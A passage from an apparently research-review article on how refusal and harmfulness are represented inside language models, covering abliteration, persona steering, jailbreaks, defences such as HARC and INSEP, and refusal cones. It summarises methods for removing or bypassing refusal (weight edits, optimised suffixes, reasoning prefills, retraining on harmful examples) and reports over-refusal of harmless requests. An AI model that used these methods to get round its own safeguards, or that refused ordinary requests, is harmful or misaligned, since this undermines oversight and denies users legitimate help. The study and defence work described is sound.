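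The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because simply pushing the model to refuse would not make it answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. That direction could make the model judge requests as more harmful but also favour words like "No", which would hide the change in judgement. The researchers found similar results with other versions of the question. Using answer words with no connection to refusal, such as "red" and "blue", would remove the ambiguity.

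Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgments in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Llama-3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a second experiment that matched the steering strength to that of a random control. He therefore relies only on the Qwen result.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

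A model might refuse to explain how to kill the lights because it mistakes the question for one about violence, or it might represent the question as harmless and refuse anyway because the word "kill" triggers refusal. Because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, researchers can tell which has happened.

Zhao and colleagues' results mostly support the second explanation. They classified harmless requests that each model had refused, using the harmfulness score at the end of the request, averaged over layers. The score identified 100% of them as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, classified 84.4%, 50% and 50% of the same requests correctly. The models therefore often refused requests that their own activations represented as harmless.

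A single word can cause such refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that in eight models, words associated with harm shifted the activations just before the reply along a shared direction, whether or not those words carried the meaning of the request. Steering along this direction raised or lowered the refusal rate in proportion to the strength of the steering. The researchers then measured the shift caused by every word in the vocabulary, and found that appending one word that caused a large shift could make the model refuse a harmless request.

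If a model already represents a refused request as harmless, teaching it more about harm is unlikely to stop the refusal. Training would instead need to weaken the link between the triggering words and refusal. This reasoning doesn't cover every case, since about a fifth of the requests Llama 3 wrongly refused did look harmful by this measure.

### Refusal before and after post-training

The OLMo checkpoints showed that a base model already distinguishes moral from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal also comes from pretraining by computing a refusal direction in both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3 7B, using the same harmful and harmless requests for each.

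The base model's harmfulness direction and the post-trained model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Only 5% of random directions with the same covariance as the activations exceeded 0.070, so the two are similar, but only slightly. Noisy estimates don't explain the low figure, because directions computed from separate halves of the requests were almost identical. Across 13 pretraining checkpoints, the harmfulness direction settled into its final form, but its similarity to the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

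Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 for refusal with the moral subspace's stability late in pretraining. A fairer comparison is with the moral subspace's similarity across fine-tuning, which is 0.757. Refusal still changed much more than moral content did. However, the refusal directions come from a template token, while the moral directions come from the words of a text. A base model has probably seen template tokens rarely, so part of the change in refusal could come from learning the chat format.

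Steering experiments on models including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B help clarify what post-training adds. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) added refusal directions to the post-trained models and measured how often they refused harmless requests. In Gemma, the post-trained model's own direction raised the refusal rate from 2% to 75%, while the base model's direction raised it only to 9%. In Qwen, the post-trained model's own direction raised the rate from 3% to 68%, while the base model's direction raised it to 27%.

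Directions transfer better from post-trained models to their base versions than the reverse. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models already refuse some requests, and that directions from the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models could control refusal in their base versions. The transfer was weaker in the older LLaMA 1 7B.

These results are compatible if the base model's later layers can already turn the chat model's direction into a refusal but harmful requests do not yet activate that direction strongly. Post-training would then connect harmful requests to an existing ability to refuse. This explanation fits the low cosine similarity, but it means Reblitz-Richardson's description of refusal as a "fresh post-training construction" is too strong, at least for Gemma and Qwen.

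### Refusal and moral judgment

If refusal depends on the model's representation of harm, it might also depend on the model's broader moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson computed a judgment direction by comparing activations before approving and disapproving answers. He took these activations from the same template token as the refusal direction, just before the model replies. In OLMo-3, the judgment and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

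A similarity as low as 0.10 would mean little in any case, and it means even less here because activations at that token have an effective dimension of only about 15. Random directions in such a small space are often far from perpendicular, and 5% of random pairs had a similarity above 0.41. If the random similarities are roughly normally distributed, about a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular as these two directions. The measurement is therefore not evidence of a link between refusal and judgment, and it gives no reason to think that training has pushed them apart, although Reblitz-Richardson describes it as active separation.

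An ablation experiment suggests a link between moral judgment and refusal. With the judgment direction removed, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62. Removing any of five random directions did not change the total. The result could mean that moral judgment feeds into refusal, or only that the removed direction was close to the refusal mechanism. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

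### The swap test between matched requests

To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. For example, one request in a pair asks for help embezzling an employer's money, and the other asks for help keeping honest records of it. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on one request, but replace the information about the request that reaches the decision token with the corresponding information from the other request. Measure how far the activation moves along the refusal and judgment directions.
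2. Repeat the swap, but restrict it to the component that lies within k directions of moral content. Leave everything else as it was.
3. Divide the second movement by the first.

R(k) = (movement when only k moral directions are swapped) / (movement when everything is swapped)

R(k) is 1 if the moral directions carry everything in the request that affects the reading, and 0 if they carry none of it. In the original set of 23 pairs, a full swap moved refusal by 0.0833 and a swap restricted to the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by 0.0282, so R(k) was about 0.34. Swapping three random directions moved refusal by 0.0005.

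Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 pairs and repeated the test with progressively larger sets of moral directions.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping more moral directions beyond the first three increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. With 16 directions, the moral content accounted for 24% of the effect on refusal. The same swaps changed the judgment reading, so the information was available in the activations.

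Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a representation of harm and not on moral content more broadly. His figures support the claim about morality better than the claim about harm. Swapping only the harmfulness direction reproduced about a third of the full effect on refusal. In the original 23 pairs, adding the effect of the rest of the moral subspace would bring the total to a little under half. The remainder is unexplained, though part of it may come from individual words, which strongly affected refusal in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

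The evidence about morality is also limited. A related comparison measured the gap between judgment and refusal when swapping the moral subspace. With 42 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The test also measures movement along directions instead of actual refusals. In a separate test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe ones, so its refusals may be unusually insensitive to the user's intent.

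Llama-3.1 8B gave a different result. Moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on a broad range of moral content. The result for Qwen2.5 7B fell between those for the other two models, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves it unresolved because there were only 19 usable pairs. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, the refusal direction resembles the harmfulness direction more than it resembles other moral directions, but he did not run the swap test on that model. The claim that refusal does not depend on most moral content is therefore supported by only one model, and the swap test on Llama contradicts it as a general rule.

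### How refusal depends on persona

A model's behaviour can depend on the character it is playing, even when it detects harm and forms a signal to refuse. Similarly, the preference direction in Gemma favoured harmful responses when the model played an evil character.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a persona direction that tracks how compliant a character the model is playing. They steered Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along it and tested each model on 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

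The researchers classed 42.2% of Llama's outputs as bypassing refusal and 56.2% as degenerate, which mostly means incoherent. Much of the fall in refusals therefore reflects a general breakdown of the model's output rather than compliance with the requests.

The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. An exact reversal would give −1, so the persona direction is not just the refusal direction reversed. But a large enough push along the persona direction would reduce the refusal component somewhat, so direct cancellation may explain part of the effect.

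To show that the persona component was responsible, Zhong and Li then removed it, and Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%. This is limited evidence, because they removed the component at the same point where they had added it, so the two operations largely cancelled out. Removing it after further processing is a better test. This raised the refusal rate to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, whereas removing a random direction at the same stage left it at 1.6% and 32.3%, respectively.

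Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona stops it from affecting the reply. In support, they report that restoring the refusal direction early in the computation did not bring refusals back, while restoring it later partly did. They caution that the early intervention may itself have caused problems. Their evidence comes from two small models and shows that the direction influences refusal, but not how.

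Ordinary role-play can also affect refusal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) asked models to take part in simulations of classic psychology experiments, including one on favouritism between groups. Each of the two personas it tested sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The paper does not claim that every persona would do this. Both personas included personality traits, so the effect could come from those traits or from having any assigned role.

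### Knowing about harm without acting on it

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, but how often this happens varies by model. Zhao and colleagues applied their harmfulness score to harmful requests that three models had accepted. The score classified 93.9% of these requests as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. By this measure, most of Llama 2's failures to refuse occurred despite an internal signal of harm, while many of the failures in Llama 3 and Qwen2 occurred without one.

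Chua and colleagues found that activations during a harmful answer moved along the harmfulness direction even in some cases where the request had not produced such a signal. They interpret this as the model recognising what it is writing. But activations at that stage reflect the harmful text already generated, so the signal could simply come from that text's vocabulary or subject.

Models' explicit statements show a similar gap. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted cases in which open models correctly identified a harm but still gave harmful guidance. The rate was 4% for trafficking, 39% for labour abuses, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. Some of these cases may not be failures to act on knowledge. A model could describe workplace surveillance as a threat to civil liberties and still consider a request to design such a system legitimate, since people disagree about which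 wrongs call for refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds this kind of gap in languages with little training data.

Chua and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models to activate both directions on harmful requests. Let p be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, q the corresponding figure for refusal, and m the minimum that both should reach. The penalty for a harmful request is

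max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

If m is 0.5 and a harmful request has p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, because the refusal similarity q is 0.4 below m and p is already above it. Harmless requests incur a penalty when either similarity is positive. The researchers apply the same rule to the model's replies and add terms that train the model to refuse explicitly and preserve its answers to ordinary requests.

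After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The penalty also raises the harmfulness signal, so the method trains models to represent harm as well as to refuse in response to it. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from connecting refusal to a representation of harm the models already had.

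## What the cheap removal of refusal shows

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply edit out much of its tendency to refuse requests, a practice called abliteration. The model's moral knowledge can survive this edit, which makes the edit relevant to whether models learn values.

### What stays when refusal goes

Reblitz-Richardson made such an edit to OLMo-3 7B, and the model's refusal rate on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Its accuracy on 48 moral scenarios with fixed answer options barely changed, falling from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario.

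He also compared three models before and after the edit, using a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Accuracy on moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

OLMo-3's gain here is two scenarios, so neither experiment detected a real change in its judgment. Moral probes stayed at 100% accuracy in all three models, but this is weak evidence because a probe with a wide margin can keep a perfect score while the activations get somewhat worse.

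Llama is the exception, as it kept about half of its refusals and got seven more scenarios wrong. Random edits of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction. With a weaker version of the edit, Llama still refused 90% of the requests but already got four more scenarios wrong. This fits the swap test, in which Llama's refusal depended on a broad range of moral content and OLMo-3's did not. But the models differ in many other ways, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the link as a correlation.

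Even in OLMo-3, the direction doesn't simply turn refusal on or off. A different intervention on it raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100, with the model refusing 33 requests it had previously accepted but also accepting 17 it had previously refused.

### The cost to general ability

Studies differ on what else the edit damages, probably because they use different tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The largest change was in Qwen3 32B, whose score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Removing a random direction instead gave a score of 74.8%. Four of the six models scored slightly higher without the refusal direction.

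*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. All but two of the results got worse, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms.

Both findings could be right. The MMLU test required only a single-letter answer, whereas a mathematics problem can take many steps, over which small errors compound. If the edit gave each step an extra 1% chance of going wrong, accuracy on one-step answers would barely change, but a 20-step solution would succeed about 18% less often.

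The edit may also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an edited version of each play the research director of a fund. They made 21,600 predictions about whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. The unedited models never refused the task, so there was no refusal to remove. Given the same briefings, the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. But Fafuła didn't test random edits of the same size, so any comparable change to the weights might have had a similar effect.

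### Whether the model ever held the value

The value loading problem is how to get an AI to adopt human values as its own goals. Some people consider it largely solved, because language models now contain a workable representation of human value judgments and can act on it. Others object that a value this easy to remove was never the model's own. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system has internalised a value only if it keeps to the value very reliably, and not merely by default.
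2. A small edit to the weights, or in many cases a carefully worded prompt, makes a language model abandon the value.
3. Language models have therefore not internalised the value, and the problem remains unsolved.

One reply is that models can be edited this way because people have access to their weights. Drugs and brain injuries can change people's values too, and we don't conclude that those people never had any. This reply works against the part of the argument about edits, because people would also fail the standard if "very reliably" had to cover any internal change.

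The reply doesn't work against prompts, which leave the weights unchanged and need only an ordinary user's access. If a well-chosen paragraph could talk someone out of a principle almost every time, we would doubt that they held it. In a related experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an analysis that excused a harmful request, and the model complied with 6 of 10 requests that it otherwise consistently refused. An analysis that condemned harmless requests made it refuse 7 out of 7. The samples are tiny, and openness to argument isn't a defect in itself, but these arguments didn't have to be true to change the model's decisions.

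Refusal may have depended on moral judgment even though OLMo-3 kept its moral judgment when refusal was removed. Similarly, cutting the nerve to a hand stops it from moving but leaves intact the intention that the movement depended on. The unedited model provides better evidence. It complied with borderline requests 77% of the time when it understood their moral content and 73% of the time when it didn't, so understanding made almost no difference to compliance. But complying with a borderline request is often reasonable, so this doesn't show that the model was ignoring clear wrongs.

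The edit establishes that OLMo-3 had no second mechanism for refusing requests. Its moral judgment still worked, but did not lead it to refuse. By contrast, a person who lost their revulsion at cruelty might still hold back because they believed cruelty was wrong.

The edit supports a weaker version of the optimistic view, in which a model contains a description of human values that other parts of a system can use, whether or not it guides the model's own behavior. People can likewise describe values they don't share. In OLMo-3 the description survived the edit, but it was wrong on about a quarter of the scenarios, so a system would need a more accurate one.

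### Tying refusal to harmfulness

If a model represents harm without acting on it, developers could try to strengthen the connection between the two. HARC does this by training the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues tested it against four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Another model rated how harmful the answers were, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

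| Model | Harm score under jailbreaks | Safe requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

The small models improved with almost no downside. The large ones became more likely to refuse safe requests, and on a second test the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of such refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Attacks that disguise a request as a coding task remained the hardest to stop, because the models barely represented those requests as harmful, which left the method little signal to strengthen.

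Much of the benefit comes from the ordinary parts of the method, which teach explicit refusals and preserve normal answers. Chua and colleagues also trained versions with only these parts, without tying the directions together. On the three jailbreaks in that comparison, these versions achieved about 70% of the full improvement in the small Llama model and about half in the small Qwen model.

HARC is meant to protect against prompts, and Chua and colleagues exclude weight editing from its scope. They did test further training on harmful examples, and about 160 examples returned the small Llama model to its original behaviour, roughly as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training. The Circuit Breakers defence, which changes more of the activation, partly resisted until about 400 examples. HARC changes only a small part of the activation, which helps preserve the model's abilities but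 also makes the defence easy to reverse. The RepBend defence, which alters many layers, withstood the whole test, but it had also made the model refuse 88% of safe requests.

### Spreading or hiding the refusal signal

Another remedy is to make refusal depend on more than one direction. Spreading refusal across many components isn't enough. In OLMo-3, it takes 67 attention heads to account for 80% of what the heads specifically contribute to refusal, but the edit still works because their contributions add up along the same direction.

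Refusal is harder to remove from GPT-OSS in this way. Using the direction read at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of its refusals. Using a direction averaged over its reasoning stopped 88% but left the text incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to refusal being spread across the reasoning. GPT-OSS also differs from the other models in size and architecture, so it's hard to know which property a developer should copy to make refusal harder to remove.

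Several defences try to train this kind of resistance into a model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe one called extended refusal, which spreads refusal over more token positions, and others that teach a model to keep refusing after it loses one direction. They object that these defences leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart, so an attacker can simply find another usable direction. Their own method trains the two groups to overlap along the refusal direction. It reduces

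separability = (difference between the groups' average scores)² / (sum of the groups' variances)

where a request's score is its component along the direction. Suppose harmful requests average 6, harmless ones average 2, and both variances are 1. The separability is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 3.5, it falls to 0.5. Halving every activation would leave it at 8, so the model can't satisfy the measure by shrinking its activations. Other terms in the training keep the model refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before, which forces refusal to rely on something other than this direction.

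Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and theirs had the best average score. They also checked whether the answers were coherent and direct, because a model that produces gibberish looks safe when only harm is measured. But they designed the benchmark themselves, and they didn't test retraining on harmful examples, which is what undid HARC. The method may also have a drawback that the benchmark doesn't cover. If harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, a monitor that reads that direction will distinguish them less reliably.

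Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, instead hides the signal by replacing it with random stand-ins and adjusting the parts of the model that read it. After abliteration, the protected Llama-3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected one. The protection lowered its MMLU score by less than half a point. Gemma-2 9B gained 14.70 points on refusal but lost more of its usefulness. Its rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same, so some of the added refusals may have replaced harmless answers.

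### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences protect refusal and leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer could instead filter that knowledge out of the pretraining text, so that removing refusal would expose less of it. Filtering would also make the model less useful to some legitimate users, such as someone developing a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen, and might make it worse at recognising dangerous requests. It would do little to prevent fraud or harassment, which mostly require ordinary skills, and someone with the weights could try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or including documents in the prompt.

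### Released weights and hosted models

Brugere and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model can filter requests, limit how many a user sends, monitor use and withdraw access. Refusal is then one barrier among several, and outsiders can't edit it unless they obtain the weights. HARC's protection against prompt-based attacks is therefore valuable for hosted models, even though a small amount of retraining would undo it.

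The developer of an open model has to build in its defences before release, and afterwards anyone can try to remove them from a copy for as long as they like. Refusal then mainly restrains people who don't try to remove it. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore judge the risk by what the model can do without refusal, because no one can recall the copies.

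## How many dimensions a value concept has

Abliteration removes a single direction, and in many models this is enough to stop most refusals. The usual method finds that direction by subtracting one average from another, which always gives exactly one vector, whether the examples differ along one direction or a hundred. Finding a single direction this way therefore doesn't show that refusal, or harmfulness, has only one dimension.

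### Nine kinds of harm and one direction

Suppose a model represents k unrelated kinds of harm, such as fraud, poisoning and stalking, along k perpendicular unit vectors e₁ to eₖ. A request of kind i moves the activation a distance a along eᵢ, and harmless requests stay at zero. If the kinds are equally common in the dataset, the difference of means is

d = (a/k)(e₁ + … + eₖ)

This vector has length a/√k, so the unit vector is v = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/√k. A request of any kind has a component of a/√k along v. With nine kinds, a probe on this one direction picks up a third of each request's signal.

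A difference of a/3 can be enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If a is 12 times the standard deviation of the noise along v, harmful requests average 4 standard deviations above harmless ones, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies 97.7% of each group correctly. A researcher could easily take that score as evidence of a single harmfulness dimension, although the example has nine.

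Ablating v would reveal the other directions. It removes only a ninth of the squared length of a fraud request's signal, so a probe trained on fraud alone would still work almost as well.

The direction also depends on how common each kind of harmful request is in the dataset. If stalking makes up 4% of these requests and the other eight kinds 12% each, stalking's component along v falls to 0.12a, compared with 0.35a for the others. The halfway cut-off would then catch only about a quarter of stalking requests.

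### Measures of effective dimension

Principal component analysis gives a better count. The components are perpendicular, and the variance along each one is an eigenvalue λ. Counting the components that make up 90% of the variance, as in the earlier figure for the moral foundations, means choosing a cut-off. The participation ratio doesn't need one:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives k. Unequal eigenvalues give a lower figure, which need not be a whole number. Another measure, the stable rank, divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue. For a set of vectors with eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, the measures disagree:

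| Measure | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 2 |
| Components for 90% | 3 |
| Components for 95% | 4 |
| Participation ratio, 10² / 42 | 2.4 |
| Stable rank, 10 / 6 | 1.7 |

Data preparation can also change the count. Without noise, the harmful requests in the nine-kinds example have a participation ratio of 9, but subtracting their average first reduces it to 8.

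The participation ratio depends even more on which vectors are measured. Reblitz-Richardson computed it for all the activations at a given position. At the template token just before the reply, it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 12.8 in GPT-OSS, 10.2 in Llama-3.1 8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. At tokens that carry the content of a text, it was above 33 in the three models he reports. Rescaling each entry of the activations to the same spread raised a later Llama measurement from 10.3 to 14.2. These ratios describe how many dimensions the model's activations use at a position overall, not how many refusal or morality takes up.

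His moral subspace in OLMo-3 has three dimensions because he built it from three datasets. When he used six moral foundations instead, the effective dimension was four. Yu and colleagues likewise found five foundation vectors because they chose five categories.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

SAEs seem to offer a way around such choices, because the researcher doesn't name the concepts in advance. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

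f = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b′

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero and keeps the others positive, and dᵢ is the direction the SAE has learned for feature i. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β × (penalty on the feature strengths)

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty, weighted by β, favors using few features at a time. The researcher chooses the dictionary size m.

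In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of the smallest GPT-2. The average number of features active at once stayed between about 35 and 44 across SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features.

### Feature splitting and absorption

As the dictionary grows, one broad feature often divides into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an early example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. In the same way, a larger dictionary might replace a single feature for dangerous requests with separate features for weapons, drugs and fraud, which would raise the number of harm features without any change in the model.

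Feature absorption can stop a broad feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a dictionary might contain a general feature for harmful requests and a narrow one for bomb-making. A request about bombs should activate both. But the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the general direction to the bomb feature, which can then reconstruct the request while the general feature stays at zero. If the two directions are perpendicular and the request has one unit of each, the total feature strength falls from 2 to 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for nested features like these, absorption can reduce the penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. Anyone using the general feature to detect harm would then miss bomb-making, even though the model's activation still contains the general harm signal.

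### No single correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary settles on the model's true features by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction by adding information it had missed, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so adding them made reconstruction worse, and they had to replace its similar features instead.

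Leask and colleagues found a different problem in a larger dictionary of 49,152 features, many of which were not basic units. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary's feature directions, and it rewrote each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler parts resembled the features of SAEs with small dictionaries. The breakdown is partial, because these parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

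The penalty encourages such combinations. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes, and the same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose each request involves fraud, violence or harassment, and appears in a story, a news report or a plea for instructions. A small dictionary could use six features, one for each harm and each setting, and activate two per request. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one per request. Those nine features would span five dimensions, because five suitably chosen ones determine the other four by addition and subtraction. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of dimensions.

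Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Studies of refusal also choose how many features to use. At the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steers with the average of ten refusal features, while Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ablate 250. *EmoRSS* (2026) defines a refusal subspace as the span of the K features closest to a refusal direction, so its dimension depends on the chosen K.

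### Refusal cones

A more direct approach is to search for other directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) did this with gradient descent in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made a model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, while changing its other answers as little as possible.

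They then extended the search to concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

r = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ, with no cᵢ below zero

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting one of these vectors would weaken refusal and work against the others. To check the interior, the researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

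Five dimensions is a soft limit, because the count depends on how weak a direction can be and still qualify. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

A five-dimensional cone also doesn't prove that there are five mechanisms. Even if refusal depended on a single direction, five perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it, and adding enough of any of them would cause refusal. The ablation results are harder to explain this way, because removing one of the five vectors would leave 80% of the component along that direction, though even a partial reduction might prevent some refusals.

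### How independence was tested

At a single layer, ablating v has no effect on the component along a perpendicular direction r, because

(h − (h · v)v) · r = h · r

Later layers can still convert a change along v into a change along r. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on 128 harmful requests. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, ablated each of the two in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared at each layer. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, so the two directions were not independent even though they were perpendicular.

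They then searched for directions that passed this stricter test, penalising any such effect at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B they found a direction that controlled refusal. This direction and the difference of means barely affected each other. Further searches found more directions, each independent of all the earlier ones. Later directions stopped fewer refusals, but still more than random directions did.

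The best evidence that the directions act on different parts of refusal comes from ablating them together. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional direction increased the number of harmful answers, and ablating four together produced more harmful answers than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers produced no such increase.

Wollschläger and colleagues found these directions by optimisation, so although they exist in the model, it may not use them much when processing ordinary requests. To test whether text could affect one, the researchers optimised strings of characters to append to harmful requests. The strings suppressed the direction and obtained harmful answers 36% of the time, so text can affect it, although these strings are far from normal text. All the searches for directions also used the same target answers, which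 the researchers had generated by intervening on the difference of means, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

### Secondary directions that feed a main one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks, fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those after, and extracted the main components of the change. The largest component predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as hypothetical stories or mentions of ChatGPT.

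One small component at layer 14 responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scene and told the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Such prompts are typical of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Removing that component made the model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other attacks. Removing the largest component at layer 25 made it stop refusing entirely.

Such selective damage is good evidence that the smaller component has its own role. But Pan and colleagues traced the influence of the secondary directions to the dominant one in later layers, so the smaller component isn't an independent route to refusal. Many cues can feed one decision, and the number of dimensions then depends on which layer one measures. After supervised fine-tuning, a single component accounted for the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed then peaked around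 layer 20 and fell to one at the last layer. After training on preferences between answers, the number was still rising at the last layer.

The training data probably also affected the number of directions, since the model had to learn several styles of jailbreak. Pan and colleagues expect more varied data to produce more directions. Their method also leaves out anything the model could do before the training.

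Later work also finds a strong main direction and weaker additional ones. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablation was much less effective when it left out the main direction, and adding the weaker directions to Qwen3 8B mostly produced nonsense or no change.

### Different kinds of refusal and harm

Another way to look for dimensions is to compute a direction for each kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* does this for eleven kinds, from dangerous requests to incomplete questions, and typical pairs of directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. If every pair had a similarity of 0.5, 55% of each direction's squared length would lie along their average, compared with 9% if the eleven directions were perpendicular. Part of this overlap may be artificial, because ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting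 the same pool of harmless requests, which can make even unrelated concepts look alike.

Ablation gives better evidence of a common component. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 87% of refusals of harmful requests in a Qwen model, 81% in Gemma 2 and 70% in Llama 3. Ablating a direction computed from a single kind stopped at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama, perhaps because each of these directions overlaps only partly with the common component, so removing it leaves the rest in place. But the paper also says that ablating a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its report that ablating that direction stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma.

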